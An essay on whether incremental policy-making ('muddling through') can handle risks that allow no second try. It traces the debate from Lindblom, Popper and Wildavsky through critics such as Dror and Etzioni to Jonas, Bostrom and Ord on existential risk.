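# Can Muddling Through Manage Risks That Allow No Second Try?

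## What muddling through is and what it needs to work

Muddling through, or incrementalism, means making public policy in small steps. Officials compare a few options close to the present policy, pick one, watch the result and adjust. The Yale political economist Charles Lindblom named the practice and gave its best-known defence in *The science of "muddling" through* (1959). It has worked tolerably well for many policies because governments can usually repair their mistakes. But the method needs a second try, and with some risks there might not be one. A nuclear war, a slow change in the atmosphere or a technology that escapes control could do damage that nobody can repair. Political scientists, risk analysts and philosophers disagree about how far muddling through can manage such risks, and about what should support or replace it.

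### The root method and the branch method

Lindblom criticized the ideal of decision-making that then dominated the teaching of public administration. He called it the root method because it starts again from fundamentals each time, and he described how an official in charge of inflation policy would have to follow it. The official would first list every value at stake in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, protecting small savings and preventing a stock market crash. He would have to work out how much of one value is worth giving up for more of another, which means finding out what a whole society wants. Then he would list every possible policy, from strict central control without prices or markets to a free market without public controls. He would use economic theory to predict the effects of each and choose the one that yields the most value overall.

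The risk analyst Tony Cox (2019), in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, expresses the root method mathematically as choosing, from the set *A* of possible policies, the policy *a* that maximizes the expected benefit *R*(*a*). In these terms, Lindblom's complaint is that officials have neither *A* nor *R*. There are too many options to list and search, people disagree about what counts as a benefit, and often no single authority has the power to choose. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, pointed out that the US federal budget document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, for spending of about $70 billion. He doubted that any person or committee could make the thousands of comparisons that a full review requires.

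The branch method, or method of successive limited comparisons, starts from existing policy. Using it, the same official would aim simply to keep prices level, perhaps with some concern for full employment. He would ignore most other values, and would admit this if pressed. He would think of a handful of measures, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, and compare them only where they differ. He would predict their effects mainly from past experience with similar measures, with little help from theory. Then he would choose, expecting to return to the problem before long.

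He would not settle his values beforehand either. Lindblom noted that many analysts find it very hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies in front of them. Under the root method, a policy is good if it is the best means to a stated end. The branch method doesn't require people to state their ends first, so it is usually enough that they agree on the policy. Legislators can all vote for a sales tax, for example, and want it for quite different purposes.

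Lindblom later called the whole strategy disjointed incrementalism. It is incremental because each option differs only a little from present policy, and disjointed because many separate bodies analyse policy without anyone coordinating their work.

For dangerous technologies, the most important part of the 1959 essay is a short passage on error. Lindblom expected policy-makers to be wrong repeatedly, but he argued that small steps would still spare them "serious lasting mistakes". They can learn from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do, and they don't have to attempt big jumps that require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each new step also tests the prediction behind the previous one. Policy-makers can often correct an error fairly quickly, and sooner than if they made large moves at long intervals.

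Cox calls this view optimistic if a single misstep could lead to disaster or ruin, a possibility Lindblom did not dwell on. The passage contains a further assumption, that a small change in policy has small effects. This is reasonable for a half-point change in a tax rate but much less obvious for a permit to sell one more chemical, where the legal change may be trivial and the consequences unknown.

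### Three claims under one name

People arguing about muddling through are often arguing about different things, because the name covers a description (governments do make policy this way), advice (they should) and a claim about coordination (they can coordinate policy without a central plan). Any of these could be true while the others are false.

There was good evidence that incrementalism described how policy was made in the United States, the country Lindblom knew best. Congressional subcommittees each reviewed their own part of the federal budget, often focusing on small details, and Congress passed separate spending bills rather than enacting the budget as a whole. *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) objects that Lindblom treated the United States, with its checks and balances and many interest groups, as the model for every country. Where one group dominates, or where leaders want to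 look decisive in an emergency, large and risky decisions may be just as likely as cautious ones.

Even if governments do muddle through, it does not follow that they should. Lindblom thought the branch method better than any other for complex problems in many circumstances, and "certainly superior to a futile attempt at superhuman comprehensiveness". That claim is modest and defensible, but it offers little guidance when both methods look bad. Jonathan Bendor of Stanford's business school argues in *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing* (2015) that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive analysis has stood up well, while disjointed incrementalism as a complete strategy has almost disappeared. Its separate techniques are thriving in many applied fields, often alongside the optimisation methods Lindblom set them against.

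The claim about coordination rests on what he called partisan mutual adjustment, in which many groups with different aims and no common director respond to one another, and policy results from their responses. He wrote in 1979 that such policies "are better described as happening than as decided upon". This process is distinct from making policy in small steps. *Assessing incrementalism* gives the example of the Chinese Communist Party, where factions constantly compete for position but decisions are not necessarily incremental.

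Lindblom illustrated the process with an imagined highway programme. A president and his advisers agree to spend far more on roads to strengthen defence, reduce congestion and promote economic growth. They do not consider road deaths, toll-road profits, homes in the way or church attendance. When the plan reaches Congress, the toll-road authorities and the states defend their interests, and the sponsors change the plan to suit them. Other groups press the officials who carry out the programme. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are driving on Sundays and look for a way to win them back, without needing to know that the highway programme contributed to the problem.

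Lindblom defended policy-makers who leave important consequences out of their analysis on the grounds that somebody else will attend to what they neglected. He admitted that this could take a decade, and might happen only once the neglected value was clearly in danger. A ten-year delay is acceptable when that value is Sunday driving. But the defence holds only if the damage can wait to be repaired and some group can notice it and press its case, which people not yet born are unlikely to do.

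### The cycle of trial and error

Underneath the politics is a simple loop. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates hazardous technologies by two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, set it out in five steps:

1. Establish a policy.
2. Observe its effects.
3. Try to correct the effects nobody wanted.
4. Observe the new outcome.
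5. Correct again.

Monetary policy is a routine case of muddling through. Officials set a target for the money supply, check whether the actual figure overshoots it, and tighten or loosen policy accordingly. Monetarists and Keynesians both work this way, though they disagree about which adjustment to make.

The steps in the loop need not be small. A government can impose a sweeping ban and loosen it as reassuring evidence comes in, which is still trial and error, though hardly muddling through. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the loop works only if the effects of errors are mild enough to bear and intelligible feedback arrives reasonably soon after the policy begins. Intelligible feedback is information that shows whether a policy is going wrong.

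"Reasonably soon" depends on how fast the harm grows and how long a decision can wait. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. In the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, even a few years was too long to wait, because the planners feared that Germany would build one first. They therefore pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, rather than trying one and waiting for the result before trying another.

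Lag also includes the time between a correction and its effect. By 1985, climate scientists were warning that most of the warming from gases already in the air might not have happened yet. If so, a government that waits for visible warming before it cuts emissions has already committed itself to more warming.

Even prompt feedback can be useless if nobody can interpret it. Suppose a police department puts more officers on the subway and crime falls. The patrols may have worked, or the drop may be due to a better economy or a change in the weather. Crime could also have risen for unrelated reasons, hiding the effect of patrols that did work. A department that draws the wrong lesson may repeat the tactic in another district, where it fails. Morone and Woodhouse suspect that causes are often this hard to separate in social policy, which means that trial and error can go wrong even where nothing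 catastrophic is at stake.

Both conditions come in degrees, so the two authors cross them to form a matrix:

| | Feedback fairly prompt and clear | Feedback slow or hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors bearable** | Routine budgeting: overspending soon shows in the accounts, and the next budget can correct it | Police patrols: crime rises and falls for many reasons besides the patrols |
| **Errors severe** | Running a nuclear reactor: a malfunction can show itself quickly, but a core melt could be a disaster | Nuclear waste disposal: some consequences may stay hidden for hundreds or thousands of years |

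Ordinary trial and error belongs in the top left. Morone and Woodhouse admit that the borders are hazy and that a problem can move across them. Economic policy, for example, is a standard case for small adjustments until the economy falls into a serious recession. Morone and Woodhouse's archetype of the worst combination, severe errors and no usable feedback, is a crisis. Information is scarce, time is very short, and there may be nothing left to adjust by the time decision-makers learn whether they chose well. A reactor also leaves little time, but its designers can work for years beforehand on what happens when an operator makes a mistake.

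### When an error cannot be undone

Irreversible harm is harm that cannot be undone at a bearable cost within the time that matters to the people affected. The definition includes cost and time because few harms are absolutely irreversible. A poisoned aquifer may take centuries to regenerate, which is permanent for the town above it, although the town may be able to pipe in water from elsewhere. The loss of a species is final, and the damage will spread if other animals in its food chain depended on it. The people who caused that loss can still learn from it and protect the next species, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to learn.

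Irreversibility alone does not defeat trial and error. Governments often take steps they cannot take back. *Assessing incrementalism* distinguishes reversing a decision from remedying its effects, which Lindblom tended to treat as the same thing. In one of his examples, a traffic engineer introduces one-way streets to ease congestion. The scheme is harder to reverse than it looks, because it gains defenders once it is in place. Political scientists call this path dependency, meaning that past decisions make some later ones harder. The engineer may still be able to remedy the trouble by other means, such as new signals, without restoring the old streets. Learning by error requires either a remedy of that kind or a loss small enough to live with while people learn from it.

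An existential catastrophe allows neither. The term covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count even if many people survived. Machine learning researchers have a related worry on a smaller scale, that a program learning by trial and error may wreck itself, or whatever it controls, before it has learned enough. Cox borrows their term "safe learning" for the requirement that a learner survive the learning process, and argues that any formal account of muddling through has to include it.

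There are three main positions on such risks. Defenders of small steps hold that governments know too little to plan against dangers they have never faced, and that modest moves with quick correction remain the safest option. Critics hold that governments must foresee and prevent the worst dangers before the first failure. One of these critics, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from the error. Advocates of what political scientists call intelligent trial and error hold that governments can keep learning from mistakes if they first set up protections that keep errors bearable and reveal them early. These advocates include Morone and Woodhouse, who describe five strategies for averting catastrophe.

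## The case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper defended small steps almost twenty years before Lindblom did. His main concern was how much a society can learn after acting, whereas Lindblom's was how little an official can analyse beforehand. Popper set out the argument in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites*.

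### Learning from one change at a time

Popper compared two kinds of social engineer. The Utopian engineer draws a blueprint of the ideal society and then works out how to build it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils of the existing society and tries to reduce them by changing one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts. He may have an ideal society in mind too, but his next reform does not depend on it.

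A government that changes one institution has a fair idea of what to change back if things go badly. But if it rebuilds the farms, schools, courts and tax system in the same five years and food runs short, people can blame whichever part of the plan they already disliked. In his later book *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper advised the piecemeal engineer to avoid reforms so large that he cannot "disentangle causes and effects".

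Sweeping reform also damages feedback. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for years, so its rulers have to ignore many complaints, and they will ignore the sensible ones along with the rest. Even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out that his measures are failing, because authoritarian rule discourages criticism. Ideals also change over those years, so the people who inherit the half-built society may want a different one, and the sacrifices already made may have led away from it.

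Popper considered the objection that small experiments teach little about large societies. He agreed that a socialist village inside a capitalist country would be a poor test of socialism. But he argued that a new tax or penal law gives realistic results, because it operates in the real society and leaves most of it unchanged. Engineers can design a whole factory on paper, he answered, because they and others have already made the mistakes on models and in older factories. Planning on that scale works only within the range of past experience. This is a reason to doubt a grand plan for an unfamiliar technology, and equally to doubt any confident claim that the technology is safe to release.

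Popper had ambitious aims. In the same lecture he called for institutions to prevent war between states, and in 1940 he wrote that this was "not even a very difficult problem".

American health care is an awkward case for him. Econlib's article, drawing on a book by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, describes it as the product of decades of piecemeal repair, in which each reform created problems for the next one to fix. Health reformers rarely have the stable rules or the quick, accurate feedback that let car designers refine the same model for fifty years. Changing one institution at a time helps only if the rest of society stays stable long enough for somebody to see the effect.

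### Quick steps and unfinished analysis

By 1979 critics had been calling Lindblom's method timid for twenty years. He replied in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* that they had confused the size of a policy change with the kind of analysis behind it. A government can study radical options at length and still move gradually, and it can also make an enormous change after almost no analysis, as some have done in starting wars.

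Lindblom thought that all analysis of complex problems is incomplete, whatever the size of the policy change. Analysts who aim at completeness still leave things out, but by accident. He preferred that they choose their simplifications deliberately, and called this strategic analysis. Disjointed incrementalism is one version of it. He also wanted some speculative and even utopian thinking about possible futures, to widen the range of options people consider. An official could therefore follow the 1979 essay and still study a worst case in detail while changing policy in small steps.

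Lindblom also argued that a rapid series of small steps can change a policy more than an occasional big reform, partly because each step provokes less opposition. A government that tightens a pollution limit by 5 percent a year will more than halve it in fourteen years, which may be sooner than it could win a majority for a single 50 percent cut. Lindblom blamed much of the paralysis in American policy on the number of groups able to veto change, and those groups would resist large changes even harder.

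This is a good answer to the charge of conservatism, but it creates a problem when effects are slow to appear. If the effects of a step take ten years to appear, a government that takes a step every year will have taken ten before it learns anything about the first. Taking those ten small steps is much like taking one large step without knowing its effects.

The economist John Kay gives a business example from the 1960s, when the management theorist Igor Ansoff put Lindblom's 1959 essay in an anthology, mainly to make fun of it. Ansoff admired the ambitious strategies of two American conglomerates, Litton Industries and TRW, and compared the French glass-maker Saint-Gobain to an old lady who moves with slow, deliberate steps. Litton gradually broke up and TRW shrank back towards making car parts, while Saint-Gobain became a multinational with 200,000 employees. The planners' success had looked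 obvious at the time, though three companies are very weak evidence and slow-moving firms fail too.

### How preventing errors can cost lives

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the bolder claim in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safe by taking risks, and that a government which tries to prevent every error will make people less safe.

Wildavsky had sketched the argument nine years earlier, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm. To satisfy the rule, an inventor has to rule out every accident anyone can imagine, and the list has no end. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

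Wildavsky held that the same objects and activities produce both safety and harm, so banning a new technology because of its dangers also removes whatever protection it would have given. The old dangers go on killing people, and a regulator who counts only the risks of the new product will miss these harms. Walter Olson's review of the book, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* in Reason, notes that people consume more saccharin when regulators ban the sweetener cyclamate, and that utilities burn more coal and wood when opponents block nuclear power stations.

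Wildavsky then asked how a society should prepare for dangers it cannot identify. He distinguished anticipation, predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear. Resilience depends on resources that are useful in many emergencies. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* lists wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and organisational capacity among them. It also quotes the liability expert Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income does about as much for a 45-year-old factory worker's safety as removing every hazard from his workplace. A government that spends heavily on preventing an imagined danger that never arrives has less left for the dangers it actually faces.

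*Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky's book, recounts his comparison of the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with the slightly weaker one that devastated Managua, Nicaragua, a year later. Wealth surely mattered, but the comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because wealthy cities survive earthquakes partly by enforcing building codes, which are a form of anticipation.

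The last part of the argument is what he called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a whole system can remain stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Bankruptcies help an economy adapt, for example, and a government that rescues every large firm makes the whole economy more fragile. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a long review of the book, the sociologist James Short accepts much of this but points out that the rule works only if one part can fail without bringing down the others. In tightly connected systems, failures spread, so the rule gives no reassurance about an accident in one laboratory or missile base that could destroy everything else.

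### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

By Short's account, Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. A river town that floods most springs should build a levee, because it knows roughly when the water will rise and how high the levee must be. Where either kind of knowledge is poor, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a preventive measure may do more harm than good. The summary of his chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* sets stricter conditions for prevention, requiring people to know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then to act accordingly.

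These conditions all concern knowledge, but Wildavsky had earlier used a different test, the size of the loss. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, they wrote, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The 1979 letter likewise recommended guarding against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they occurred.

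The two tests conflict when a danger is both unprecedented and unrecoverable, because people know too little for prevention to work but could not recover if they waited for the harm to occur. Wildavsky and Weiner recognized that imaginable nightmares are potentially limitless, and that a society could exhaust itself preparing for disasters that never come. The 1979 letter offers a partial answer. Wildavsky wanted the country to have several sources of energy, and said he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the industry. Such a limit reduces the damage from an accident without requiring anyone to predict which accident will happen.

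Short's other objections concern the evidence. Wildavsky inferred from longer lives that the benefits of new technologies had outweighed their dangers. Short replies that scientists discovered many of the "new" hazards by monitoring public health, and that governments helped to lengthen lives by organising that monitoring, which is a form of anticipation. He adds that the people harmed by an error are often not those who gain from the trial, and that companies and governments with short-term interests may conceal what went wrong. Concealment especially damages Wildavsky's case, because people can't learn from errors they don't know about.

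The link between wealth and health is also weaker than Wildavsky suggested. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, accepts it on average but notes that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. None of this justifies the rule of no trials without guarantees, but it does mean that a society needs regulators and researchers to look for errors as well as entrepreneurs to try new things.

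### Von Neumann and dangers the size of the world

Popper and Lindblom wrote mostly about ordinary reform. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended small steps against dangers to the whole planet. In the magazine essay *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that industrial civilisation was running out of room. For two centuries, faster machines had mainly let people work over larger areas in the same time, and this expansion had eased the tensions it created. The Earth's size limits that expansion, and he thought the world had nearly reached the limit. He feared that in nuclear war even a minor invention might be decisive before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

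Von Neumann considered two master plans. The first was to ban the dangerous technologies, which he thought unworkable because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. The second was to abolish war, but the resolve to do so after 1918 had lasted only twenty years. The remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Watney has since applied the phrase to AI policy in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Von Neumann expected political institutions to change a great deal, but he did not think anyone could design the new ones in advance. In a passage that the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, he observed that even smaller technological changes had "profoundly transform[ed] political and social relationships".

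Requiring "correct" decisions is a stricter standard than Lindblom's, since he counted on repairing mistakes. If a single wrong decision were fatal, and each decision had a 99 percent chance of being right, a sequence of a hundred would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Von Neumann did not claim that every mistake would be fatal, and most are not. But his remark about countermeasures describes a danger that develops too fast for mistakes to be corrected. He argued for small steps largely by ruling out the two most sweeping alternatives. Many other protections are less ambitious than a world without war but go beyond day-to-day improvisation.

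### Objections from policy studies

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected to Lindblom's method in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that it suits a society whose present policies are broadly satisfactory and whose problems, and means of dealing with them, change little. A slightly better version of an intolerable policy is still intolerable, and experience with earlier steps is a poor guide to a new problem. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for inertia.

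Lindblom's defenders can reply that comprehensive planners understand new problems least, and that small steps can be quick when the present policy is bad. But Lindblom had already accepted a limit to his method. *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), which he wrote with the philosopher David Braybrooke, sorts decisions by the size of the change and by how well people understand it. The book assigns disjointed incrementalism to small changes that people understand poorly. It lists no established method for large changes that people understand poorly, such as wars, revolutions and crises. The planner's difficulty with new problems therefore doesn't show that small steps would work on them.

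The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that small steps needed a sense of direction, because without one they might lead back to where they started or scatter. In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), he proposed a compromise and illustrated it with weather satellites. A comprehensive planner would photograph the entire sky in fine detail and end up with more pictures than they could analyze. An incrementalist would photograph only the places where storms had formed recently, and miss storms that formed elsewhere. Etzioni would use two cameras, a wide-angle one to cover the whole sky roughly and another to examine whatever looked suspicious.

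He applied the same idea to decisions. When the Korean War began, American defence spending rose from about 5 percent of national income to about 10, and later budgets made small adjustments around the new level. An analyst who looked only at the adjustments would miss the more important decision that set that level.

Incrementalists can accept most of this, since Lindblom allowed for speculation about distant possibilities, and Etzioni agreed that small decisions often prepare the way for fundamental ones. Meteorologists know what a storm looks like because they have seen thousands, but it is harder to know whether anyone would recognise an unfamiliar danger in the wide-angle picture.

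Some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. Paul Schulman, a political scientist, argued this in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), using the American space programme as his example. A country that spends half of what a Moon landing costs does not reach the Moon. Such a programme needs a large commitment of money and political support from the start, and it tends to decay if that commitment shrinks. Some protections are similar. A levee along half the riverfront, for example, protects no one from a flood.

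Yet Econlib's article lists Apollo among the successes of piecemeal engineering, with some justification. NASA flew ten crewed Gemini missions in 1965 and 1966 to practise techniques such as docking. After a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, it redesigned the spacecraft, and it sent two crews to orbit the Moon before a third landed there. Schulman was right that the government had to make a large commitment, but within it the engineers could still work by trial and error, sometimes with terrible results.

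Ian Lustick's *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980) is the most useful of these critiques for dangerous technologies, because it examines the conditions under which small steps work. One condition is that effects change fairly smoothly with causes. In a shallow lake, extra fertiliser running off the fields may make little visible difference for years, until the water turns green and stays green even after farmers cut back. Anyone judging by the earlier increases would have expected the next to be harmless too. Another condition is that people can divide a problem into parts and work on each separately. If the parts interact strongly, an improvement in one may do more damage in another.

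An incrementalist can fairly answer that planners don't know where the thresholds are either, and that a small step over a threshold may do less damage than a large step. This defence is reasonable for the lake, because the town can live with green water while it learns, but it fails where crossing the threshold at all would be a disaster.

### What a formal model adds

Bendor, whose later survey found incrementalism's techniques still thriving, grew impatient with these debates and tried to settle some of them mathematically in *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995). In his model, policy-makers with limited judgement return repeatedly to a problem and compare the current policy with new alternatives. This allowed him to test separately the benefits of searching close to current policy, trying repeatedly, and having several people work on the same problem.

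Lindblom's best-known claim did worst. Bendor found that the advantage of searching close to present policy fails in many plausible circumstances. A much simpler calculation than his shows why it might. Suppose that a proposal is equally likely to improve policy by an amount *s* or to worsen it by *s*, and that officials judge correctly which it is with probability *p*. They adopt it if they think it is an improvement. The expected gain is then

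½*ps* − ½(1 − *p*)*s* = (*p* − ½)*s*.

If officials judge large and small proposals equally well, larger ones are better on average, because officials can turn down most of the bad ones. Lindblom would say that they judge small changes more accurately, which is plausible, but accuracy on large changes would have to fall a long way before small steps did better. A step of size *s* = 1, judged with accuracy *p* = 0.9, has an expected gain of 0.4. A step five times as large has a lower expected gain only if *p* drops below 0.58.

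Repeated tries and multiple decision-makers fared better. In the simple calculation, every further round adds an expected gain as long as *p* is above one half. If two offices work independently, each with a 60 percent chance of finding a remedy, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will find it. Bendor proved that both benefits hold when policies in different areas do not conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. Under other realistic kinds of conflict, the benefits can disappear. For example, a transport department and a housing department might each keep improving its own policy in ways that undo the other's work, and further tries would only repeat this.

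So the parts of Lindblom's case that hold up best are about being able to try again, and have little to do with the size of the steps.

### A search with two peaks

Small steps can also lead a careful searcher to the wrong choice. Suppose a city is deciding how many buses an hour to run on each route. A few buses help people who have no car. More buses cost more but attract few drivers, until service is so frequent that people don't need a timetable. The city can discover each of the following values only by running that level of service for a year.

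| Buses per hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Net benefit** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The city starts with one bus an hour and changes the number by one each year. Two buses are better than one, so it keeps the change. Three are worse than two, so it goes back to two and stops. It has read every result correctly but ended up with a benefit of 6 when 10 was available. To do better, it would have to jump straight to seven, because every service from three to six buses an hour is worse than two. From seven, small steps would take it to nine.

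Callander (2008) found a similar trap in a model of voters who learn about policies through repeated elections. The voters' experiments frequently led to good policies, but sometimes policy-making got stuck at a poor one. Programmers who use this kind of search often restart it from several random points and keep the best result. A country can't restart, though it can sometimes learn from its neighbours' experiments.

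Now suppose the city picks a service at random from three to ten buses, with equal probability. Four of the eight choices are better than its present two buses, by 2.5 on average, and four are worse by the same average amount. A bold experiment is an excellent bet when mistakes are reversible, because the city keeps a gain every year but bears a loss for only one year before returning to two buses.

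Suppose instead that the numbers are settings for a dangerous technology, and that one of the eight higher settings destroys the city. A blind jump carries a one-in-eight chance of ruin, a risk that no bus service could justify. If the fatal setting is five, a city that searches cautiously never reaches it, because it tries three, finds that conditions have worsened, and turns back. If the fatal setting is three, the city reaches it on the second move. Small steps protect the city only if conditions become noticeably worse before they become fatal.

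## The case that some risks allow no second try

A city that reaches the fatal setting on its second move has nobody left to read the result. Philosophers who study threats to humanity as a whole have built an argument on this point:

1. People can manage a danger by trial and error only if some of them survive each error and can use what it taught them.
2. An existential catastrophe leaves no survivors, or none who are able to recover.
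3. Therefore nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe how to prevent the next one.
4. Therefore people have to manage such risks by foresight, finding the danger and preventing it before it happens even once.

Almost by definition, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. The conclusion about foresight also depends on whether people can foresee such dangers well enough to do better than they would by reacting to lesser ones, and most of the disagreement is about whether they can.

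### From Jonas to Ord

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) gave an early version of the argument in *Technology and Responsibility*. He held that modern technology had outgrown traditional ethics, because people could now damage the whole biosphere and so had become responsible for it. Jonas observed that nature's vulnerability was "unsuspected before it began to show itself in damage already done", so people had discovered it through mistakes that they survived.

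In his later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas turned this concern into a rule that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one than to the good one. He argued, in terms that would have appealed to Lindblom, that evolution can withstand countless mistakes because it works through tiny changes in individual organisms. Modern technology loses that margin of safety by compressing many small steps into a few enormous ones. He also thought that people choose the first step freely but find the later ones hard to refuse. Jonas accepted that a person may gamble with his own life, but he thought nobody had the right to risk humanity's existence for any gain.

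Jonas therefore added a duty and a way of handling uncertain evidence. His rule is difficult to apply because there is usually a bad prognosis for every option, including doing without the technology. It also makes forecasters hard to judge. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, and he thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. That is fair to the alarmists, but foresight still has its own feedback problem, because when people heed a warning and no disaster follows, they often can't tell whether they prevented one or reacted to a false alarm.

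In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) defined the category of risk that had worried Jonas. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. He classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. This excludes even a conventional world war or ten years of Nazi-style rule, since humanity could eventually recover from either.

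Bostrom argued that people are badly prepared for risks that allow no second try because their instincts and institutions developed through repeated disasters, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. He concluded that governments must be willing to act beforehand and accept the moral and economic drawbacks of doing so.

Acting before a danger has been demonstrated could do great harm. Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had invented machines that would soon let somebody build self-replicating robots capable of destroying the biosphere, and that a few countries refused to accept controls. If persuasion failed, Bostrom would accept a preemptive attack on those countries, because waiting for a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end". But if the forecast was wrong, the attackers would have started a war for nothing and might never learn of their mistake.

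Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), added an estimate of what is at stake. If the Earth remains habitable for a long time, he argued, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on it. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million. He also argued that humanity should keep its options open because people are still confused about what is ultimately worth having.

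This arithmetic explains why a low probability of disaster doesn't satisfy advocates of foresight. It also creates a difficulty for them, because almost any speculative threat can justify almost any expense if the possible loss is large enough. Bostrom's 2002 paper proposed as a rule of thumb that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects that people can influence the distant future in many other ways, and that this single aim makes sense only if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. The argument about second tries doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that extinction would be very bad and that nobody could correct it.

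In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) extends the argument to institutions, which he says should ensure that humanity never suffers even one existential catastrophe, including a permanent global tyranny. This standard is demanding because risks accumulate. According to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. That number is a personal judgement, but if the same risk recurred every century, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of avoiding one for four centuries.

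Ord is also the clearest of the three about what people lose when they cannot use trial and error. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he pointed out that errors provide data and create the political will to change. To measure the probability of something that happens once in a hundred tries, a scientist might want a thousand tries. For existential catastrophe there are no such tries, and a long record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe a failure. Forecasters have to rely on reasoning and the best indirect evidence, which most scientists find uncomfortable.

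Political will may be even harder to find. Ord told Axios that trial and error works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, which may last a couple of election cycles or sometimes a few generations. He was talking about COVID-19, which experts had predicted and which was never likely to cause human extinction. So trial and error can also fail for rare disasters that don't threaten humanity's survival.

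A person can accept this argument and still think well of technology. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) noted that life expectancy in the United Kingdom had doubled over 150 years, from about 40 to 80. Those figures include deaths caused by new technologies. They accepted, as Wildavsky did, that the benefits had far outweighed the harms. But a good average over past technologies does not rule out a future technology that causes a catastrophe with no recovery.

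### Learning from smaller errors

The argument rules out learning from the final error, but not from smaller errors or similar ones elsewhere. Bostrom acknowledged this in a footnote, noting that smaller meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of one large enough to destroy the species. He thought that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent.

A 2001 accident with mousepox, a virus that is normally fairly harmless to its hosts, falls somewhere in between. Australian researchers trying to control mice modified the virus and accidentally made it deadly, even to many mice immune to the original strain. Bostrom, Beckstead and Ord all treat the accident as a warning about engineered human diseases. But it killed only mice, and biologists learned something important from it. Within two years another team had made an even deadlier strain and found treatments that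 protected mice against it. Bostrom was alarmed that the Australian researchers had published their work, because the openness that let others learn from the accident may also have helped anyone who wanted to repeat it with a human virus.

People can learn more from a small disaster if a large one would happen in the same way. Small and large meteors obey the same physics, so small impacts help people predict large ones. People learn less about a deliberate attack from a laboratory accident, because the attacker will try to defeat whatever precautions they took after the accident. People who write about advanced AI disagree about whether small failures would resemble large ones. *Won't we just muddle through, like always?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that early errors would leave no survivors.

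The argument still allows small steps. A government worried about a new kind of virus research can start with the harmless strains, or restrict the work a little more each year. But it can't count on repairing the damage after the worst outcome, so it needs some other reason to think the next step is safe.

The argument also applies to few risks. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) reserves special caution for harm that is both irreversible and widespread, and recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis where a mistake can do only limited damage. This is sensible, but regulators have to sort the risks before they know how large the damage would be. A regulator who wrongly classes a risk as limited will manage it by trial and error.

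### What waiting is worth

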